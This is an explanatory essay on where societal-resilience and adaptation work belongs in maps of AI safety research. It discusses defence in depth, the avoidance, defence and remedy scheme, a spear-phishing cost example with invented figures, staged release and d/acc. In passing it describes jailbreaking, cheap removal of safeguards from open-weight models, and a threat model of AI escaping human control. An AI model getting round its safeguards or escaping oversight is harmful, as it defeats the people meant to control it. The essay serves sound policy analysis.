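# Societal resilience as the outermost layer in maps of AI safety research

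## What the outermost layer of an AI safety map is

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or the combined effect of many systems on a society. It ranges from interpreting the internal computations of a language model to, on some accounts, checking orders for synthetic DNA. A map of AI safety research divides the field into areas and lists the work in each. Some mapmakers also count the papers, people or money in each area, which can help identify coverage gaps, the areas that receive too little work for their importance.

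Funders use such maps to decide where money should go, newcomers to choose a problem, and research institutes to plan a programme. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hope that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, can inform research funding. A badly placed boundary can therefore misdirect grants as well as readers.

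Some maps of AI safety research stop at the companies that build AI systems. Others add an outermost layer for work done outside those companies to limit harm from capabilities that have already spread.

### Two ways to sort the work

Many maps of AI safety group research by the stage of a system's life at which it applies. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has four such areas. Risk assessment informs decisions about whether to build and release a system. Development covers technical methods that engineers apply before release, and control covers tools for monitoring a released system and intervening. The last area, societal resilience, covers preparing society for failures and misuse. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had only three areas and included research on strengthening society's infrastructure in the control area.

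The other method is to ask where an intervention acts on the path from a system to a harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) break that path into five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to various users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm results, and further damage follows. Capability-modifying interventions act on development or diffusion, changing which capabilities exist or who can get at them. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing a model to a small group first. Measures that act on the last three steps leave the capability and its spread as they are, and Bernardi and colleagues sort these into avoidance, defence and remedy.

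The two methods usually put the same work in the same place, with exceptions at the edge of the outermost layer. One exception is when a company monitors its own service for misuse by customers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus places this monitoring under societal resilience because it happens after a system is deployed. Bernardi and colleagues, however, class closing a customer's account as a measure against diffusion, which makes it capability-modifying and puts it outside the outermost layer.

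### Defence in depth

The word "layer" belongs to the idea of defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, explains it with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, but together they substantially reduce the risk of infection. The report also illustrates the idea as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a harm gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up.

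That picture works best when the holes are in different places for different reasons. Safeguards that all belong to one developer often lack this independence. A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter the model's outputs and suspend suspicious accounts, but a single decision to publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) opens a hole in all three slices. Users can then run the model on their own machines, without the filter or the accounts, and retrain it until it stops refusing.

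The outermost layer of an AI safety map consists of protections that people other than AI developers can provide. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials as well as advice, and the suppliers of those materials can check who is ordering what. Hospitals, banks, power companies and election officials can help protect against other kinds of harm. All of them can act without knowing which model an attacker used or who built it.

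Defence in depth is an imperfect description of the outermost layer. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. A slow loss of jobs across an economy is hard to picture as something slipping through a hole. But Bengio and colleagues also count unemployment insurance and retraining as resilience measures, so the layer includes some work that doesn't fit the cheese diagram well.

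### The climate parallel

Bernardi and colleagues explain their idea by comparing it with climate policy, which has long combined mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to limit warming itself. Adaptation limits the damage from the warming that still happens. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to their paper, gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples of adaptation. A flood barrier reduces the damage at whatever temperature the world reaches, without changing the temperature.

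Societal adaptation to AI means reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. Mapmakers can use this condition as a test. If a measure reduces harm only because fewer people can get hold of a capability, it is not adaptation, however worthwhile it may be. In principle, adaptation also includes making better use of a technology's benefits, but Bernardi and colleagues concentrate on harm.

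Adaptation is a substantial field in climate policy, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that it receives 27% of total climate finance. They give no such figure for AI. In 2024 their impression was that people working on the risks of relatively modest AI systems already relied largely on adaptation, while people working on more advanced systems concentrated on the capabilities themselves.

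The parallel is imperfect. Bernardi and colleagues themselves point out that AI contributes to harm in far more indirect and unpredictable ways than climate change or smoking does, which makes it harder to know what to adapt to. Adaptation to AI also has to deal with adversaries such as fraudsters, who, unlike a flood, look for weak points in the defences.

Road traffic may be a closer comparison. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles until around 1970, then began to fall even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. This is decent evidence that a society can keep a powerful technology and still reduce the harm from it, but the long rise in deaths beforehand suggests that doing so can be slow. Some of these measures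 changed the car and others changed how people used it, so modifying a technology is harder to separate from adapting to it on the road than in the atmosphere.

### An earlier scheme with three layers

The idea of a final layer that limits damage is older than the debate about AI models. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that keep most disasters from coming close to wiping out humanity. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that one already under way becomes global, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. People live scattered across the planet, some cut off for months at a time or with years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

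They advised policymakers to spend on all three layers. The first improvements to any layer are cheap and later ones cost more, so a large enough budget usually does the most good when it is spread. Large asteroids are an exception. Once one hits the Earth, a response can do little to keep the disaster from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. A small budget may also be best spent on a single layer.

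This scheme has similar layers to the one in the 2024 adaptation paper, but they cover different things. Resilience in the 2020 sense starts to matter only after a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would count most of what an AI mapmaker would put in the outermost layer, such as a bank's fraud checks or a city's plan for restarting its power grid, as prevention or response. The scheme from Bernardi and colleagues is also smaller in scale. One of their examples is a manipulated election, which is serious but far short of extinction.

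### Two meanings of resilience

"Resilience" has several meanings in this literature. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it to mean humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe well enough to survive in the long term, and they acknowledge that this is a special use. Two other meanings matter more for maps of AI safety.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt. A resilient society can repeatedly identify and assess the risks from AI, develop and compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice and measure whether they worked. Bengio and colleagues use a wider meaning in the *International AI Safety Report*, where a society is resilient if its systems can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds "identify" to the start of that list. Both of these wider definitions resemble the one that the United Nations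 uses for disasters of every kind.

In the wider sense, a hospital's backup generator is part of its resilience because it keeps the wards running during a power cut. In the sense of Bernardi and colleagues, the generator is an adaptation, and resilience is the ability to foresee the power cut, compare the generator with other options, and fund and test it. A country with many generators could still have low resilience in this second sense if it is bad at noticing new threats.

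Neither meaning is simply correct. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes societal resilience as a contested term that covers several capacities: coping with a disruption in the short term, planning and adjusting over the longer term, and transforming the system altogether. Bernardi and colleagues' meaning is closest to the second, while the *International AI Safety Report* definition also includes the first.

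From here on, societal resilience means a society's capacity to adapt, and societal adaptation means the reduction of harm that this capacity makes possible. The wider sense of resilience appears only in descriptions of organizations that use it. The narrower sense is more useful for mapping research because it separates adaptation measures from the ability to produce them, and anyone counting the work in an area needs to know which of the two they are counting.

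### Why the layer drew attention

The argument for adaptation begins with the falling cost of training. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to another estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. These figures are old for the field, but the argument depends only on the trend. If a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, a rule that applies to everyone who reaches it will have to cover smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps one day individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable.

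They concede that rules may remain feasible if they apply to whoever is currently at the frontier, rather than to a fixed level of capability. So the argument from cost does not make safeguards at the leading companies pointless. It concerns what happens a year or two later, when many others have the same capability.

Safeguards also fail, and some developers release models without them. The French company Mistral, for instance, has published some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine moderation for themselves. When a developer does add safeguards, a small team with access to the weights can often remove them cheaply. Users without the weights can still get past many safeguards by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the model ignores its restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but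 remains relatively high.

Open-weight models combine these problems. Anyone can download their weights, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. These models now trail the best closed ones by only a short time. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and in July Bengio and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 12 months in the Singapore Consensus, depending on the capability. This lag is roughly the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do with a model, so the true buffer could be longer or shorter.

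Developers can do something to make open models safer. The *International AI Safety Report* includes evidence that removing harmful material from the training data prevents malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, it reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. The company was testing its own models, but the result suggests that some safeguards survive release. However, a careful developer cannot control other developers, who may take less care.

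Another argument for adaptation is that capability-modifying interventions hinder beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, which would be true even if every safeguard worked. Removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist trying to stop an epidemic. If society can block the harmful use at some later point, the knowledge can stay available. This gives people who favour open release, as well as those who fear it, a reason to want the outermost layer.

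By 2026, the argument for societal resilience rested on observed harms as well as forecasts. The Singapore Consensus made it a separate area on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction showed prevention was not enough. It also reported that scientists broadly expected offensive cyber skills like those of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to spread and cause disruption within months, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards.

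Someone can think adaptation is urgent and still doubt that it belongs on a map of AI safety research. The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, not policy, yet its goals for resilience include teaching the public to recognise AI-generated scams and helping institutions recover from disruption. It is debatable whether those are research topics, let alone technical ones.

Fraud investigators, epidemiologists and network engineers were limiting the kinds of harm this layer covers long before anyone drew such a map, but most of them would not describe their work as AI safety. A map that counts only work labeled AI safety will probably show few papers here, and a funder may see the layer as the most neglected part of the field.

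## Sorting interventions into avoidance, defence and remedy

To include work that nobody calls AI safety, a mapmaker has to recognise it by its effect. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme makes this possible because it sorts each measure by the step at which it reduces the damage.

The paper presents the scheme as an aid to brainstorming, without claiming that the threats in its examples are likely or that the measures would work. People mapping the field need more from it, because they have to assign every measure to a category, and a few of the paper's measures are hard to place.

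### The steps from capability to harm

The chain runs from development and diffusion to use, then to an initial harm and its impact. Some harmful uses are deliberate, while others are ordinary activities with a worrying chance of causing an accident. Bernardi and colleagues note that "operation" would be a more general word than "use", because an AI system that has escaped human control may not have a user.

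Bernardi and colleagues define the initial harm roughly as an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate one of their rights. "By default" means before any later help, so a worker who loses a job to automation has suffered an initial harm even if a compensation scheme then pays more than the job did. In a deliberate attack, the initial harm occurs when the first stage of the attacker's plan succeeds. The impact that follows can include deaths, lost income or weaker national security.

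A society can intervene just before any of these steps. Capability-modifying interventions come before the first two. For example, a company can decide not to build a risky system, or sell access to it through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding a copy.

Avoidance acts before the harmful use. It makes that use harder, usually by keeping the user away from something the plan requires, or riskier for the user, by creating a credible threat of punishment. Military strategists call these two approaches deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Defence assumes the harmful use will happen and acts before the initial harm, to make the attack fail or achieve less. Remedy assumes the attack has succeeded and acts before the impact, to limit what follows.

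Bernardi and colleagues describe their terms as similar but not identical to those used in law and risk management. Legal scholars distinguish a wrong, an injury and the resulting damage, and risk managers distinguish a cause, an event and its consequences.

### A procedure for sorting

Their scheme works best as a series of steps:

1. Fix a threat model, which is a description of one particular route from an AI system to a harm. "Cybercrime" is too broad, because it covers attacks with different victims that call for different measures.
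2. Name the use, the initial harm and the impact. Bernardi and colleagues suggest starting with whichever of these is of most interest and working out the others from there.
3. For each one, ask what would lower it if everything before it had already happened.
4. Check that each measure would still help if the same people had the same AI capabilities. If it would not, it is a capability-modifying intervention.

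The check on capabilities follows from Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation, although they do not list it as a separate step. Sorting most of the hard cases depends on it.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email written to deceive a particular person. A cybercriminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such emails in bulk, hoping to reach sensitive information on a company's systems. Sending the emails is the use, and the initial harm occurs if the criminal gains access. The impact could be that the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

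For avoidance, the company could make the names and contact details of its staff harder to find. Its defences could include anti-phishing training, software that warns staff about suspicious emails, and a rule that very few people can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, the company could keep some false and misleading documents on its servers, so that the buyer can't trust what the thief has sold. Governments could also make it less attractive for the company's staff to work for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of little use without the know-how of the people who wrote them.

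Bernardi and colleagues warn that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which people can fit to the framework in various equally valid ways. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, divide a similar attack on a large American company into six parts: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that the phishing works, the chance that the group creates and installs malware, the chance that it achieves its objectives once inside, and the financial damage.

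A measure against malware is a remedy if the initial harm is unauthorised access, because the criminal has already got in, but a defence if the initial harm is the theft of money or data. A mapmaker can choose either definition but should apply it to every measure against that threat, or similar tools may end up in different categories for no good reason.

### Putting numbers on spear phishing

The definitions suggest a simple multiplication:

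expected loss = number of campaigns × chance that a campaign succeeds × average loss from each success

This formula is an interpretation of Bernardi and colleagues' definitions and does not appear in their paper. It treats avoidance as lowering the number of campaigns, defence as lowering the chance of success, and remedy as lowering the loss from each success. The figures in the example below are invented.

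One version of the spear-phishing example in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* is useful here because the criminals want money. Suppose they run 1,000 campaigns in a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for an expected loss of $10 million. Visible policing then cuts the number of campaigns by 20%. Better spam filters lower the success rate to 4%. Banks get better at recovering stolen money, which reduces the average loss by 25%.

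| Measures (invented figures) | Campaigns | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $10m |
| Avoidance only | 800 | 5% | $200,000 | $8m |
| Defence only | 1,000 | 4% | $200,000 | $8m |
| Remedy only | 1,000 | 5% | $150,000 | $7.5m |
| All of them | 800 | 4% | $150,000 | $4.8m |

Together the measures remove 52% of the expected loss, although none of them cuts its own factor by more than a quarter. The combined saving is $5.2 million, less than the $6.5 million total of the separate savings, because each measure reduces only the loss that the others have left. The value of a measure therefore depends on what else a society is doing. The remedy, for example, saves $2.5 million if it is the only measure but $1.6 million if the other two are already in place. If it cost $2 million a year, it would be worth buying only in the first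 case.

The same arithmetic shows how adaptation can work while losses rise. Suppose a new model triples the number of campaigns that criminals would run. The expected loss would be $30 million without any measures and $14.4 million with all of them. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a given level of capability and diffusion, so the right comparison is with $30 million. Comparing the $14.4 million with last year's $10 million would wrongly suggest that the measures had failed.

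Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate one of these factors. Professional forecasters had put the chance that a criminal group creates and installs working malware without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then estimated that the language models of early 2025 raised it to between 30% and 35%. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' answers because they had misinterpreted the question. If the estimates are right and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises by 20% to 40%. Defenders would have to cut one of the other factors by roughly 17% to 29% to offset this.

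AI can also change several factors at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers: they can launch more attacks, succeed more often, and target larger, more valuable and better defended victims. A larger victim has more to lose but is probably harder to break into, so a tool that helps attackers target larger victims raises the loss per success and may lower the success rate.

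Defenders' measures have mixed effects too. When the success rate of phishing falls from 5% to 4%, some criminals may give up, while others may send more emails to compensate, especially if a language model writes them at almost no cost. The multiplication is still correct if someone measures all its factors after the criminals have reacted, but it goes wrong when a planner changes one factor and assumes the others will stay the same. Estimates for a single measure have the same weakness, even when they come from careful trials of phishing training.

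An insurance payout of $50,000 reduces the victim's loss by 25%, but it leaves the insurer $50,000 poorer, so society's total loss is unchanged. Bernardi and colleagues still count compensation as a remedy, because spreading a cost can reduce harm. That is reasonable, since a loss that would bankrupt one small firm does much less damage when thousands of policyholders share it. The benefit of insurance is therefore greater than the change in total dollars lost, but smaller than the reduction in the victim's loss.

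Finally, the $10 million is hard to observe, since real companies already have spam filters and police already arrest fraudsters. Gandhi and colleagues faced a similar problem while writing *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They considered defining a society's vulnerability as the harm that would result without any meaningful response, but judged this precise and difficult to put into practice. It is usually better to start from the measures already in place and estimate what one more would change.

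### Elections, infrastructure and automated decisions

Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to three larger threats. In their election example, someone uses AI to make false videos or recordings of politicians, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters hold false beliefs relevant to the election, such as the wrong date for voting. The impact is an election that no longer expresses what voters want, along with less trust in elections generally. Another effect is the "liar's dividend", which means that a politician can dismiss genuine evidence once people think they can't tell real footage from fake.

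Avoidance here includes laws against election interference and a requirement that social media users prove they are human, which makes it harder to spread material through fake accounts. Defences include public awareness campaigns and tools that detect AI-generated content so that platforms can remove or label it. A remedy could be an impartial investigation or, in extreme cases, a new vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, although Bernardi and colleagues recommend caution about doing so.

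Whether a correction is a defence or a remedy depends on when people see it. A label shown with a fake video is a defence, because it may stop viewers from believing the video. A correction that reaches them a week later is a remedy, because they already believe the video by then and the correction may keep that belief from affecting their vote.

In the infrastructure example, a small terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid or a communications network. Such groups may be more willing than governments to attack because they fear retaliation less. The initial harm is that the system is damaged or shut down, and the impact includes deaths and economic losses. States have already attacked infrastructure without AI, and Bernardi and colleagues cite attacks on electricity supplies in Ukraine and on nuclear facilities in Iran.

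*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests agreements between countries for tracking and prosecuting cyberterrorists as avoidance. Its defences include AI that finds and patches software weaknesses, and networks through which organisations share information about attacks. Its remedies are compensation, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid. The paper also counts detecting intruders inside infrastructure systems as avoidance, which is surprising because an intruder who is already inside has presumably begun to use AI. This classification makes sense only if "use" means the final act of sabotage, since detection would be a defence if the use started with the break-in.

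The last example involves no malicious actor. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, and all of them face pressure to do so. AI systems may also produce work that humans struggle to check, which leads institutions to rely on AI auditors. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The impact ranges from bad individual decisions to humanity losing control of its future.

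For avoidance, governments could restrict automation in certain high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Defences include requiring human involvement in important decisions, auditing AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and protecting whistleblowers. As one remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its post, as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

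Bernardi and colleagues define the initial harm here as the loss of oversight, before any decision has gone wrong. This definition is useful because if the initial harm were the first disastrous decision, restoring human oversight would count as a defence, and remedy would include little besides cleaning up.

*Societal Adaptation to AI Human-Labor Automation* (Rymon, 2024) extends the scheme to economic disruption, using it to analyse mass unemployment. The use here is a company automating a job, so avoidance means discouraging something that most companies do for ordinary reasons and that may make goods cheaper. A government that wants those benefits will probably rely more on remedies, such as income support and retraining, than it would against terrorism, which has no benefits to preserve.

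### The adaptation cycle

A list of measures soon goes out of date, so a society has to keep assessing risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice, which is the cycle Bernardi and colleagues use to define resilience. Measuring how well a response works helps people understand the remaining risks, and they use that information in the next round.

Assessing risks requires information from every stage of a system's life. Before development, companies can report how much computing power they plan to use, which indicates where new capabilities are likely to appear. Before release, developers and outside experts can test a model for dangerous capabilities. After release, companies can publish statistics on how customers use it, and application providers can log what AI agents do. Incident reports reveal harms that nobody predicted. Early information is more useful because it leaves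 more time to respond. For instance, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure in anticipation of AI that could find security flaws.

Researchers choosing a response have to consider whether it reduces harm, what it costs and how it affects beneficial activity. They can study these questions with models, controlled trials or natural experiments. Sometimes the right response does not exist yet and somebody has to invent it, as engineers did with airbags.

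Putting responses into practice may be the hardest part. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. In 2024, according to press coverage they cite, the UK's AI Safety Institute had not received access to frontier models before their release, partly because it had difficulty coordinating with similar institutes elsewhere.

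Speed matters because some harms are hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a major labour market disruption, which could cause mass dissatisfaction and instability that would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. If open-weight models trail the frontier by a year or less, a society that needs several years to complete the cycle once will still be assessing a risk after the capability has spread.

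The paper ends with nine recommendations, and few of them are adaptation measures by its own definitions. Criminal penalties for harmful uses are a form of avoidance. Public education about AI and the use of AI for protection are mostly defences. Five build the capacity to adapt: better measurement of risks, outside scrutiny of developers, incident reporting, international cooperation and more funding. Staged release, which gives access to a few users first, is a diffusion measure.

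### Penalties and other measures that act out of order

Bernardi and colleagues count punishing fraudsters as avoidance rather than remedy, even though it happens after the harm is done, because its main purpose in their framework is to discourage people from committing fraud. The threat is credible only because courts do punish people, but the benefit comes from the frauds that criminals decide not to commit.

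A measure's category depends on which step it reduces, regardless of when it is put in place. For example, a hospital may install a generator years before an attack, but the generator is a remedy because it helps only once the power is off.

Some measures fit more than one category. If a court orders a fraudster to repay the victim, the repayment is a remedy, and the prospect of having to repay can deter fraud, which is avoidance. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. A map can list such a measure under both categories, as long as it counts only once in any total.

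Software patching fits better under defence than avoidance, because a patch blocks an attack whether or not the attacker knows about it. Penalties, by contrast, deter only people who have heard of them. Bernardi and colleagues list patching as a defence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes patching infrastructure as a way to keep the resources needed for severe harm high, which sounds more like avoidance. That description is also accurate, because an attacker who expects to fail may not try.

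These rules do not carry over to other maps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help a society recover, or make it less vulnerable to the next one. It puts checks on orders for synthetic DNA and multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity) together under resistance. In the scheme from Bernardi and colleagues, the DNA checks are avoidance, because they keep an attacker away from materials, while the login requirement is a defence against an attack already under way. The report puts legal liability for undisclosed synthetic media in its "adapt" group, but Bernardi and colleagues would call it avoidance. Anyone combining the two maps therefore has to sort each measure again.

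### Research on overseeing AI

In the loss-of-control example, the last defence listed is research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish, even when humans cannot supervise them effectively. This is an odd place for it, because much of this research aims to change how AI systems behave. Bernardi and colleagues count making a system more likely to refuse harmful requests as a development intervention, and by that standard, so is training a system to follow human wishes.

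The category depends on who applies the research and to what. If a developer uses an oversight method to train a model, the public gets a different model, so the work is capability-modifying. If a hospital uses the same method to check the recommendations of a model it has bought, the model is unchanged and the method is a defence. The hospital's audit also counts as a defence under the check on capabilities, because it would help even if every other hospital and company had the same model.

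A paper may describe an oversight method that can be used both to train a model and to catch errors in a finished model's decisions. The most practical rule is to place the paper according to the use its experiments test. Papers that test the method in training go with the developer's work, and papers that test it on a finished model's decisions can go in the outermost layer. Many papers will test training, so counting all oversight research as defence would make the layer look much larger than it is.

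### Staged release

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. That is a good reason to do it, though staged release is not itself a form of adaptation.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) combines staged release with adaptation. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to partners including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities spread. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system.

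Restricting access to Mythos Preview is a diffusion measure, while repairing OpenBSD is a defence. Once attackers have an equally good model, the restriction no longer protects anyone, but the repair still protects every machine that has it. A useful test is therefore how much of an intervention's benefit would remain if everybody had the capability tomorrow, with whatever remains counted as adaptation.

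This rule also prevents a mapmaker from counting too much. Finding a flaw does not reduce the success rate of attacks until someone fixes it, and in April Anthropic was still withholding the details of many flaws the model had found until fixes were ready. On 6 October 2026 the company announced three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities for security professionals. The tiers determine who can use which capabilities, so they belong with diffusion, and only the repairs that those professionals make belong in the outermost layer.

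### Marks on AI-generated content

Marking AI output appears in more places in the paper than any other measure. Making outputs easier to identify as AI-generated is an example of a development intervention, and watermarks that a company adds through its API are an example of a diffusion intervention. Tools that detect AI-generated content are a defence in the election example. The discussion of the cycle also includes watermarks as a way to find out where people have used AI.

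These classifications can all be right because they refer to different actions. A developer adds the watermark, which changes what users get from the system. A platform or journalist later looks for the watermark and decides what to do about the content. Some products cover both steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions Google's SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated content and identifies it.

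Marking AI-generated content and detecting the mark are classified separately. Adding the mark is capability-modifying, whether it happens during training or when the company's service produces an output. Looking for the mark and acting on it is a defence if it stops people from being deceived. If researchers use detection only to measure how much AI-generated content is in circulation, it is part of risk assessment and adds to a society's resilience without directly reducing harm.

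Detecting marks is a weak defence against someone who uses a model that doesn't add them. Cameras and editing software can instead record a genuine photograph's origin and edits. This doesn't change any AI system, so it counts entirely as defence, and it would still help even if every forger had a model that left no marks.

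## Deciding which technologies count as defensive

Bernardi and colleagues start with a threat and ask where a measure acts against it, while other writers start with a technology and ask whether it helps people protect themselves or attack each other. Anyone mapping AI safety research is likely to meet both methods. For example, *Defence in Depth*, a unit in BlueDot's AI safety course, includes a layer for withstanding dangerous AI actions. Its main reading is an essay on defensive technology, and Bernardi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* is an optional reading.

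Starting with the technology suits funders, who often choose between projects that build things. But they have to judge whether a technology is defensive before they know how people will use it, and informed people often disagree on that judgment.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the principle behind this method in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban prevents every violation. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the natural environment.

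Bostrom argued that people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for instance, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons.

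In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips, and American pressure has restricted its sales to China since 2018. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

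Bostrom's principle is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, and only the second half belongs in the outermost layer of a map. Speeding up a vaccine leaves the AI system as it is, whereas slowing the development of a dangerous AI system is capability-modifying because it changes which capabilities exist.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted the principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three classes that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as refusal training modifies a language model. Defensive technologies reduce its risks without modifying it, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk.

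Safety technologies therefore belong with the developer's work and defensive technologies in the outermost layer. Substitutes are harder to place. If a hospital buys a simple program for reading scans instead of a general-purpose AI agent, it avoids a risky use of the agent, but the agent still exists. If the simple program sells so well that nobody builds the agent, it has changed which capabilities exist. Substitutes do little about malicious use in either case, because a terrorist has no reason to choose the safer product.

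The method works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. They present their approach as one way to generate policy options that still need wider assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach to match its title, so a literature search for only one name will miss work.

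### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a political position in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential.

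Buterin believes people govern themselves more freely in places that are easy to defend. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Asia where mountains helped communities stay out of reach of states. On the open steppe, people had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to give everyone the protection that mountains gave the Swiss. These examples illustrate the idea but don't prove it, since Swiss democracy also had other causes.

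The 2023 essay divides defence into four domains. The two physical domains are large-scale infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war, and biology, which includes vaccines, rapid tests and clean indoor air. The other two concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a hacker emptying someone's digital wallet is an attacker, so stopping the hacker is cyber defence. People disagree much more about which political posts are misleading, so he puts protection against such posts in a separate domain, info defence. His favourite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to posts if users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

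Buterin admits that he is stretching the word "defence" to cover some of these tools. Pol.is, for example, helps a community find points on which its factions agree, and there may be no attacker. On a map of AI safety, such a tool needs a threat model to count as adaptation. It might qualify if the threat is AI-generated propaganda that divides a community.

His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), widens the boundary further to include technologies that help people thrive as well as survive. Solar panels and batteries, for instance, support economic growth and also supply power when a grid fails. That may be a good reason to build them, but counting all solar spending as AI safety would make a map's spending total useless.

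### Three questions for a mapmaker

Buterin's aims in the follow-up translate into three questions about a technology:

1. Does it help defenders more than attackers?
2. Does it work without a central authority?
3. Does it still help when attackers have it too?

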